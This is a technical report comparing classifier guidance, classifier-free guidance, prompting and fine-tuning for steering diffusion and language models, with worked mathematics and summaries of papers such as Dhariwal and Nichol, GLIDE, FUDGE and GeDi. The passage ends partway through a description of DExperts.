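# Classifier Guidance for Steering Generative Models, Compared with Prompting and Fine-Tuning

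## What steering means, and three ways to do it

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text, sound or other data resembling the examples in its training set. Without steering, it produces whatever was common in that set. Steering means getting outputs that also meet some condition the user wants, such as a picture of one breed of dog, a reply without insults, or an address in valid JSON (a strict text format that other programs can read). Three methods are common. Prompting changes the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. Classifier guidance leaves both the input and the model unchanged, and adjusts the output while the model is generating it. A second network, the classifier, estimates whether the unfinished output is likely to meet the condition, and the sampling program uses that estimate to adjust the next step.

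*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" only for methods that alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit paper from IBM Research, uses it for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model's behaviour. In this report, "steering" has the wider sense, which suits a comparison of methods better, and "base model" means the model before any steering.

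### What a generative model samples from

Researchers usually assume that the training examples came from an unknown probability distribution over all possible images or texts. Training fits a neural network so that its distribution, $p(x)$, comes close to the unknown one. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the field this way and says that once the approximation is good, we can draw any number of new samples $x$ from $p(x)$. A random number generator determines each draw, so changing its starting number, called the seed, changes the output.

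Diffusion models, the family behind most of the image work discussed below, learn to remove noise from images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) describe the training loop in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Each iteration takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ at random, and mixes random noise into the image. The resulting image $x_t$ has a little noise when $t$ is small and is almost entirely noise when $t$ is largest. The network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and the training penalty is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to move to a slightly cleaner image, and repeats. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 such steps for most of their images, and 25 with a faster sampler.

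The predicted noise has a second reading, which guidance depends on. The score of a noisy sample is the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$: for every pixel, it gives the direction and the rate at which a small change would make the whole image more probable. A noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ converts into a score by a known factor:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

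Here $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise at step $t$. The minus sign is there because moving towards a more probable image means removing noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) built a general framework on the score. The noising process is fixed in advance, so a network only has to learn the score at each noise level to run the process backwards.

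Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before. The probability of a whole text is then a product,

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, covers the usual ways of picking a token, including temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

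Diffusion and autoregressive models give a classifier different inputs during generation. Partway through, a diffusion sampler has a noisy version of the whole image and can still change any part of it. An autoregressive model has only the beginning of its output, and ordinary decoding does not revise what it has already generated.

### The steering problem

Write $y$ for the condition. The base model offers $p(x)$. The user wants $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of outputs given that they meet the condition. Bayes' rule connects the two:

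$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a given output $x$ meets the condition, and a network that estimates it is a classifier. The term $p(y)$ is how often the base model's outputs meet the condition without steering. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a complaint, and the condition $y$ is that the reply is polite. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of readers who would call reply $x$ polite.

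| Reply | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Product | $p(x \mid y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Warm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is $p(y)$, and dividing each product by it gives the last column. The neutral reply is the most probable, although the warm one is more polite, because the base model's probabilities still count. This keeps steered outputs similar to the base model's, but it also means that reweighting can't produce anything to which the base model gives zero probability.

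If a new reader judged the steered replies, the share called polite would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54, up from 0.30 without steering. Even with Bayes' rule applied exactly, many replies still fail because the classifier is uncertain. This is one reason practitioners multiply the classifier's contribution by a guidance strength $s$ greater than 1.

The sum is easy with three replies, but images and paragraphs have too many possibilities to list, so the last column can't be computed. An exact alternative is to generate freely and keep each output with probability $p(y \mid x)$. This takes $1/p(y)$ attempts on average per accepted output, which is about three in the example and a thousand for a condition that the base model meets once in a thousand tries. Another option is to train a model of $p(x \mid y)$ directly, but *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy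 Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) notes that every new condition then requires retraining the entire model. Training a classifier for the new condition takes much less computation.

### Where each method acts

Miehling and colleagues sort control methods by whether they change the input, the weights, the activations, or the process that turns the model's predictions into an output. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and classifier guidance changes how predictions become an output. Ostermann and colleagues compare generation to a ball rolling over a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and an intervention during generation deflects the ball on its way. By intervention they mean changes to activations, but the comparison fits classifier guidance just as well.

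Prompting steers a model through its input, without changing the weights or the sampling. For a text model, the prompt may be an instruction alone or an instruction with a few worked examples; for an image model, it is usually a caption. Prompting works only if the model has already learned in training to link such words to suitable outputs. Its well-known weakness is that small changes in the wording, or in the order of the examples, can change the result considerably, as both Ostermann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues point out.

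Fine-tuning trains the base model further towards the desired behaviour. It may update all the weights or, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), learn a small correction and leave the original weights frozen. The training signal can be examples of good outputs, human preferences between pairs of outputs, or scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict such preferences. All of these work for diffusion models too. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) lists methods that treat the denoising steps as a series of decisions for reinforcement learning, and others that backpropagate the gradient of a reward directly into the weights.

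Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, so that the model learns to follow prompts in general. It complicates comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. A raw language model only continues text, so getting a chat model to follow a prompt relies on fine-tuning that someone else has already done.

Classifier guidance uses the output or gradient of a separate classifier to change each sampling step. In a diffusion model, the gradient adjusts every denoising step. In a language model, where the technique is called guided decoding, the classifier reweights the candidates for the next token. In *From Instruction to Output*, Zaib and Alhazmi (2026) argue that control during sampling has some effect on vocabulary and length but little on tone or the structure of an argument. However, their examples are constrained search and adjusted sampling, which do not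 use a classifier. A classifier trained to recognise tone answers part of their objection. Structure is harder to control because the first lines of an essay give little indication of how it will be organised.

### What each method asks of the user

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the base model | Its input | Its weights, or a tuning service run by the provider | Its prediction at every step (for text, the logits) |
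| Gradients | None | Through the base model | Through the classifier for images; often none for text |
| Labelled examples | None, or a handful | Good answers, preferences or a reward | Examples marked as meeting the condition or not |
| Training | None | The base model, or a small addition to it | The classifier |
| Extra computing per output | A longer input to read | Little or none | The classifier, at every step |

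The choice of method often depends first on access to the model. Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can only prompt it. Standard classifier guidance for images requires control of the sampling loop, which most hosted services do not give, but it does not require gradients through the base model.

Classifier guidance needs a labelled dataset, which Dhariwal and Nichol named as a limitation of their method. Prompting needs hardly any examples, while full fine-tuning needs a lot of data and hardware. Ostermann and colleagues mention models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the risk that training on a narrow task makes a model forget other skills. Fine-tuning also has to be repeated each time the objective changes.

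The order is reversed at generation time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends counting calls to the network, because those dominate the running time. A plain sampler with 250 steps and one call per step makes 250 calls. Classifier guidance adds 250 forward and backward passes through the classifier. Classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier with the difference between a model's conditional and unconditional predictions, doubles the base model's calls to 500. Variants that use gradients without training a special classifier are also substantially slower than unguided sampling, because of the backward pass at each step, according to *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026). A fully fine-tuned model needs the same compute per output as before. So, on compute alone, fine-tuning is the better choice for a fixed condition and millions of outputs, and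 the other two methods are better when conditions change every week.

### Precision and stability

Precision here means the share of outputs that meet the condition, or the satisfaction rate. If 870 of 1,000 outputs are valid JSON, the rate is 87 percent. A program can check a hard rule like that one, but politeness requires a judge. The judge should not be the classifier that did the steering, because guidance pushes outputs towards high scores from that classifier.

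Other authors use "precision" differently. In image research, it commonly measures fidelity, as the fraction of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Recall measures diversity, as the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. A model that generates realistic cats when asked for corgis could have very high precision in this sense and a satisfaction rate of zero. Ostermann and colleagues use "precision" to mean how far a method changes the intended behaviour while leaving the rest alone.

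Stability is how little satisfaction and quality change with the random seed, the wording of the prompt or the settings. It is close to what Ostermann and colleagues call reliability, which they define as stable behaviour under repeated trials, varied inputs and shifting conditions. A new seed should give a new picture, but if the method is stable, the new picture will still meet the condition and be as good as the last.

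An average can hide how much a method's results depend on phrasing. Suppose two methods both average 80 percent over two phrasings of a request, but one scores 80 on each and the other scores 98 and 62. Anyone who tested only the phrasing with the 98 would pick the second method. Testing only one setting can mislead in the same way. Miehling and colleagues varied the strength of a method that makes a small language model attend more to its instructions, generating ten answers per prompt to allow for chance. Strengths of around 10 to 15 worked best. At higher strengths, the answers got worse and the model also followed its instructions less well, even though the method was meant to improve instruction-following.

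### Where classifier guidance came from

The idea dates from the paper that introduced diffusion models, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015). The paper lists among the models' advantages that the learned distribution is easy to multiply by a second function, which gives the numerator of Bayes' rule. If that function is smooth, the multiplication only slightly shifts the mean of each denoising step. The paper demonstrates this on a photograph of tree bark with a 100 by 100 pixel square missing. The second function held the known pixels fixed, and the model filled the hole, continuing a crack that ran in from the left.

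Song and colleagues used a classifier in that role five years later. They trained it on images at every level of noise and added its gradient to the score of a model trained without class labels. This let them generate images of a chosen class, such as automobiles or horses, at 32 by 32 pixels. Dhariwal and Nichol, who credit both papers, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at up to 512 by 512 pixels, and multiplied the gradient by an adjustable strength.

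"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis," the paper that made classifier guidance popular, used it mainly to let diffusion models give up variety in exchange for sharper pictures. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, could already do this. The paper's headline results therefore measure image quality and variety, and only indirectly how often a picture showed what the user had asked for.

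## Guiding a diffusion model, step by step

An unguided diffusion sampler follows the score of noisy images, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$. To produce images that meet a condition $y$, it must follow the conditional score, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y)$, which is the base model's score plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for $y$.

### Splitting the score

Bayes' rule holds for noisy images as well as finished ones. Taking logarithms turns its products into sums:

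$$\log p(x_t \mid y) = \log p(x_t) + \log p(y \mid x_t) - \log p(y)$$

The term $\log p(y)$ is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Sahu and colleagues call the last term the guidance term. It has one entry for each number in the image (196,608 for a 256-by-256-pixel colour image), and each entry is the rate at which the classifier's log-probability rises as that number rises. The classifier must be noise-aware because it classifies partly noised images. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary classifiers make more errors on noisy samples, which makes the guidance erratic.

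The guidance strength $s$ multiplies the guidance term only:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

This is the gradient of the logarithm of $p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)^s$, which is the base distribution at that noise level tilted by the classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol also tried to get sharper pictures by scaling up the whole score, which needs no classifier, but the images came out blurry and smooth.

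### Shifting one step

Many samplers add some randomness at each step. The base model takes $x_t$ and predicts a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The sampler then draws $x_{t-1}$ from this distribution. $\Sigma$ is diagonal here, so each number in the image has its own variance.

Dhariwal and Nichol prove that the step for images meeting $y$ is the ordinary step multiplied by the classifier's probability:

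$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) \propto p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p(y \mid x_{t-1})$$

The proof relies on the noising process being independent of the label. Since $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$ with more noise, it contains no information about $y$ that $x_{t-1}$ lacks, so the classifier needs only the cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$, as input.

Drawing from this product exactly would require the classifier's output at every possible $x_{t-1}$. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids that by replacing the classifier's log-probability with a straight line through its value at $\mu$:

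$$\log p(y \mid x_{t-1}) \approx \log p(y \mid \mu) + (x_{t-1} - \mu)^\top g$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's gradient at $\mu$. The logarithm of the Gaussian is quadratic in $x_{t-1}$. Adding $s$ times a straight line to a quadratic gives another quadratic with the same curvature and a different centre, as completing the square shows:

$$-\tfrac12 (x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_{t-1}-\mu) + s\,(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g$$
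$$= -\tfrac12 (x_{t-1}-\mu-s\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_{t-1}-\mu-s\Sigma g) + \text{constant}$$

So the guided step samples from a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the unguided step, but with its mean shifted from $\mu$ to $\mu + s\Sigma g$.

Suppose a single pixel value has variance 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the classifier gradient is 5. At $s = 1$ the mean moves by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, or one standard deviation. The base model often takes steps of that size by chance. At $s = 10$ the mean moves by 2.0, or ten standard deviations, which the base model would almost never do without guidance.

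### When the straight line is good enough

The approximation is reasonable if the classifier's gradient hardly changes across the likely positions of the next image. Dhariwal and Nichol express this condition as low curvature compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$, and note that it becomes reasonable in the limit of infinitely many steps, where $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero. Using more steps does not weaken the guidance. With twice as many steps, each with half the variance, the shifts add up to about the same total, but the sampler computes the gradient twice as often.

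High guidance strength puts more strain on the approximation. Suppose that in the example above the gradient falls steadily as the pixel value rises, from 5 at the mean to zero one unit away, where the classifier's probability peaks. The curvature is then 5, which is small compared with $1/0.04 = 25$. Keeping the quadratic term gives the exact shift:

$$\frac{s\sigma^2 g}{1 + s\sigma^2 h} \qquad \text{with } \sigma^2 = 0.04,\; g = 5,\; h = 5$$

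At $s = 1$ the exact shift is 0.17, close to the straight-line estimate of 0.20. At $s = 10$ the exact shift is 0.67, but the straight line gives 2.0, which overshoots the peak by 1. The approximation therefore requires $s$ times the curvature to be small, so a step size that is safe at low strength may be too large at high strength.

### The two algorithms

Dhariwal and Nichol's stochastic algorithm uses the shifted Gaussian directly:

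1. Draw $x_T$ from pure noise.
2. Run the base model on the current image $x_t$ to get $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
3. Run the classifier on $x_t$ and backpropagate the log-probability of $y$ to the pixels, which gives $g$.
4. Draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu + s\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the image is clean.

Strictly speaking, the starting noise should also depend on $y$, but at the highest noise level images of every class look nearly the same. The algorithm also takes the gradient at $x_t$, while the derivation takes it at $\mu$, but the two points are close when the steps are small.

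Their other algorithm is for denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a sampler that can run without randomness after the initial noise. As Lu (2026) explains in a textbook on generative models, each update estimates the finished image from $x_t$, then adds the predicted noise back at the next, lower noise level. DDIM works with an ordinary diffusion model because the network is trained on one noise level at a time. For the same reason, it can skip most levels, which according to Lu makes sampling ten to a hundred times faster.

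The shifted Gaussian is no help here. A deterministic step has zero variance, so the shift $s\Sigma g$ would be zero too. Dhariwal and Nichol instead went back to the split score and converted it into a noise prediction, using the factor $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ that relates the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The usual DDIM update then runs with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the model's own prediction:

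$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

For example, if a pixel has a value of 1.0 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, with a predicted noise of 0.5, a classifier gradient of 0.5 and $s = 1$, the guided noise prediction is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. This raises the estimate of the finished pixel from 0.875 to 1.1. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.81, the value passed to the next step is 1.08, compared with 1.01 without guidance. Guidance therefore changes the estimate of the finished pixel by 0.225, but the noisy value passed to the next step by only about 0.07.

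Dhariwal and Nichol omit $s$ from their listing of this algorithm, but their table of settings includes strengths for it that differ from those for the stochastic sampler. For 256 by 256 pixel images, they chose a strength of 1.0 with 250 stochastic steps and 2.5 with 25 DDIM steps. Anyone who switches samplers should tune the strength again.

### What a guided sampler draws from

With perfect networks and very small steps, guidance at $s = 1$ samples from $p(x \mid y)$. At higher strengths, the samples deviate from the tilted distribution $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$, because the order of averaging and raising to a power matters. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images, to which the classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1. A perfect noise-aware classifier gives the noisy image the average, 0.5, and guidance at $s = 2$ weights it by 0.5² = 0.25. Sampling from the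 tilted distribution would require squaring before averaging, which gives a weight of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes this mismatch. It cites a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that the stochastic and DDIM samplers produce different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither is the tilted distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a simple example in which two classes occupy separate regions, so the classifier's probability for any clean point is 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the tilted distribution is the same at every strength. Yet as the strength increases, the samples crowd towards the edge of the chosen region. The tilted distribution is still a good guide to the direction in which $s$ pushes the samples, but not to how varied they will be.

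### Classifier-free guidance

The split score can also be solved for the classifier's gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

A model that can predict noise both with and without the condition has both scores on the right. Their difference is the gradient of an implicit classifier, one that nobody trained. Written as noise predictions:

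$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Put this into the formula for $\hat\epsilon$ and the square roots cancel:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to predict noise both with and without the class label by randomly replacing the label with a blank. Blanking 10 or 20 percent of the labels worked about equally well, and 50 percent worked worse. To sample, they ran the network twice per step, once with the label and once with the blank. If the network predicts 0.5 with the blank and 0.3 with the label, then $s = 1$ returns 0.3, the ordinary conditional prediction, and $s = 3$ returns −0.1, well beyond both.

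Papers report guidance strength using two conventions. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ that is zero for the ordinary conditional model, so their $w = 3$ is $s = 4$ in the formula above. A similar offset occurs in classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a model that already received the class label, and in theory a weight of $w$ on such a model has the same effect as $w + 1$ on an unconditional one.

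The equivalence with classifier guidance is exact only when the scores are exact. The changes along a true gradient field add up to zero around any closed loop, but a neural network's noise predictions need not have this property. As Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned predictions is therefore in general not the gradient of any classifier. Differentiating a network that outputs a single number would guarantee the property, but Lu notes that this takes two backpropagation passes, and most practitioners avoid the extra computation. There was also no guarantee that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule would produce a good classifier. Ho and Salimans relied on experiments, in which their method traded variety for image quality much as classifier guidance does.

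Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) have since proved, in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of $1/p(y \mid x)$ over the outputs. An output to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum being averaged, while one with 0.5 adds only 2, so the average mostly reflects the worst failures. The result is encouraging for precision, but it doesn't guarantee a higher satisfaction rate, and Jiao and colleagues still consider it an open question which distribution the method samples from.

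### Why it replaced classifiers in text-to-image models

A classifier can choose among the thousand ImageNet classes, but there is no list of all possible captions for it to choose from. The nearest substitute is CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a caption into vectors whose dot product is large when the two match. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a version of CLIP on noisy images and used the gradient of that dot product in place of the classifier's gradient. They compared this method with classifier-free guidance on the same 3.5-billion-parameter text-to-image model, which they had first trained further with 20 percent of the captions blanked.

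People compared pairs of images, 1,000 pairs for realism and 1,000 for how well they matched the caption. The results are on the Elo scale, as in chess ratings, with the strength of each method tuned beforehand:

| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

On that scale, the gaps mean that human raters would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71 percent of the time for realism and 62 percent for matching the caption. CLIP guidance clearly improved the match with the caption but did little for realism. When another CLIP model scored the images, however, CLIP guidance could reach much higher scores than classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that score well without matching the caption any better. This would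 be proxy gaming, and the human ratings support the suspicion.

They name two advantages of classifier-free guidance: the model uses its own knowledge instead of relying on a separate, possibly smaller classifier, and the method can handle conditions that are hard for a classifier to predict, such as text. It surely also spread because it is convenient. Ho and Salimans describe it as a one-line change to training and another to sampling, with no noise-aware classifier to build. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) calls it the de facto technique for controlling how strongly a condition affects the output. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator is therefore usually using guidance too, so comparisons of "prompting" and "guidance" for images need to specify the kind of guidance.

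### What an external classifier can still do

Classifier-free guidance only works for conditions that the model received during training. If the training captions never mention depth of field, or never name a particular species of bird, the model's conditional and unconditional predictions differ little in that respect, and multiplying the difference does not help. An external classifier needs only labelled examples. The user can train it years after the base model, replace it without changing that model, or add the gradients of several classifiers to impose several conditions at once.

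Guidance can even bring in content that the base model's makers left out. Nichol and colleagues trained a small model on data with pictures of people removed. When they put it into a public CLIP guidance program, whose CLIP model had learned from unfiltered data, the combination produced some recognisable facial expressions. This is possible because a diffusion model gives few images a probability of exactly zero, and strong guidance can take the sampler far from its usual outputs. This is a weakness of relying on filtered training data as a safeguard.

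Diffusion models can now also be steered toward new conditions without a classifier. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* describes a method that uses two signals computed in advance from labelled examples. The first corrects the pixels while the image is very noisy, and the second is a fixed direction added later to the network's activations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method produced the requested class 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for a noise-aware classifier. It needs no gradients during sampling, but it requires access to the inside of the network.

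### What a guided step costs

| Sampler | Base model, per step | Classifier, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1 forward pass | None |
| Classifier guidance | 1 forward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2 forward passes | None |
| Guidance through the estimated clean image | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

The last row covers methods that apply an ordinary classifier to the model's estimate of the finished image. The gradient must then pass back through the base model as well as the classifier, and some methods add extra refinement steps. The gradient-free method in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* ran 16 times faster than a leading method of this type.

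Classifier guidance can need the least computation of the three guided samplers, because the classifier can be small. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had 54 million parameters and their diffusion model had 554 million. If computation grows in proportion to parameter count, which is only roughly true, running the classifier forward and backward adds some 20 to 30 percent to the computation in each step, while classifier-free guidance doubles it. Training the classifier took 46 of the 962 GPU-days needed to train the whole system.

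Ho and Salimans acknowledge that each step of their method is slower because it runs the network twice. With 256 steps, their model had an FID of 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans consider the fair comparison, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

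Guided sampling still takes twice the computation. *CacheScope* (2026), a method for speeding up diffusion models, counts two passes per sampling step for the video model Wan2.1. These passes are independent, so a machine with enough memory can run them in parallel and lose little time, though the total computation is the same. A classifier's backward pass, by contrast, has to wait for its forward pass.

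## Guiding a model that writes text

Pixel values are continuous, so adding a small multiple of a gradient to a picture gives another picture. Tokens are entries in a fixed list, with no valid values between them. Inside the network, each token has an embedding, a vector of continuous numbers, and a program could add a gradient to that. But the result would almost never be the embedding of a real token, and after a small step the nearest real token would usually be the original one. Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* that the score functions that image guidance adds together are not defined for discrete data.

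Bayes' rule, however, needs no gradient. A program can use a classifier to score each candidate token, then reweight the candidates. Most guided decoding works this way. Some diffusion models for text work on embeddings throughout, so ordinary classifier guidance applies. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026), though, such guidance raised the classifier's score without making many more outputs follow the required syntax.

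### Reweighting the next token

Suppose a language model has written the tokens $w_{<i}$ and must choose $w_i$. The condition $y$ concerns the finished text. Bayes' rule for this one choice is

$$p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, y) = p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\;\frac{p(y \mid w_{\le i})}{p(y \mid w_{<i})}$$

The term $p(y \mid w_{\le i})$ is a forecast: the probability that the text will meet the condition once the base model has written the rest. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a guidance strength $s$, the rule becomes

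$$p_s(w_i \mid w_{<i}, y) \propto p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; p(y \mid w_{\le i})^s$$

Here is the rule applied to three candidate tokens:

| Token | Base probability | Forecast | Guided, $s=1$ | Guided, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

At $s=1$ the products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03. Their sum, 0.46, is the forecast before the model chooses a token, and dividing each product by it gives the guided probabilities. At $s=2$ the products are 0.162, 0.125 and 0.003, so token A becomes more likely than token B.

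With perfect forecasts and $s=1$, this procedure samples from $p(x \mid y)$ exactly. Each token contributes the forecast after it divided by the forecast before it. When we multiply these ratios over the whole text, everything cancels except $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which is the factor in Bayes' rule. Unlike image guidance, guided decoding does not need very small steps to be exact. At other strengths the cancellation fails. In the example, the products at $s=2$ add up to 0.29, but cancellation would require 0.21, the square of the earlier forecast. Guided text at high strength therefore departs from the tilted distribution, as guided images do.

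Guiding a text model with a classifier is difficult in practice because there are so many candidates for each token. GPT-2, the base model in most of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a classifier that reads one text at a time would have to run about 50,000 times for each token written. The early systems differ mainly in how they avoid running the classifier this many times.

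### FUDGE: a classifier of partial texts

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) follows the rule most closely. Its classifier reads the beginning of a text and predicts whether the finished text will meet the condition. To train it, Yang and Klein cut off each labelled text after every token and give each resulting beginning the label of the whole text. An informal letter of 50 tokens thus yields 50 training examples labelled "informal", including some that contain nothing informal yet.

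During generation, the classifier scores only the base model's 200 most likely candidates for the next token. The program adds the logarithm of the classifier's forecast for each candidate to the logarithm of its base probability, rescales, and samples. This method needs only the base model's logits, so the user can swap in a larger base model with the same tokenizer.

One of Yang and Klein's tasks was to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter. They sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 and trained three small classifiers on them, for metre, rhyme and whether the line would end a sentence. They added the three log-probabilities, which assumes that the conditions are roughly independent. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come too early in a ten-syllable line. It wrote "pretty"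 first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A classifier that scored only the words written so far would have had no basis for favouring "pretty".

Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that the text will meet the condition, because the forecasts are approximate and the program ignores every candidate outside the top 200. They keep the guidance strength at 1 because a higher value would depart from Bayes' rule.

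### GeDi and DExperts: language models as classifiers

Another way to score the vocabulary is to get the classification from language models, which output a probability for every possible next token in a single pass. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tune a small language model on labelled texts, with the label at the start of each. At every position they run it once with the wanted label $c$ and once with the opposite label $\bar c$, then apply Bayes' rule:

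$$P(c \mid w_{\le i}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(w_{\le i} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(w_{\le i} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(w_{\le i} \mid \bar c)}$$

Suppose the labels are equally common and the text is just starting. If "wonderful" has probability 0.006 under the positive label and 0.001 under the negative one, the forecast for that word is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.001), or about 0.86. A model trained on film reviews will also make "cinematic" too likely, but it does so under both labels. The forecast for that word is therefore about 0.5, and guidance does not favour it, so a classifier trained on film reviews can guide a model that is writing something else.

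The guide needs two passes to score every possible next token, instead of tens of thousands. Krause and colleagues found that GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 seconds with a 345-million-parameter guide.

The working system departs from the formula in several ways. Krause and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text, because otherwise the forecast for a long text would be almost 0 or 1, whatever the next token. They also raise the forecast to a power greater than 1 and remove candidates with low forecasts. Because language models used as classifiers tend to be less accurate than ordinary classifiers, they change the training penalty to combine the usual error in predicting the next token with the error in identifying the label.

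Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models. They fine-tune an expert on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert on text without it, then combine both with the base model:

$$\tilde P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \left(\frac{P^+(w_i \mid w_{<i})}{P^-(w_i \mid w_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

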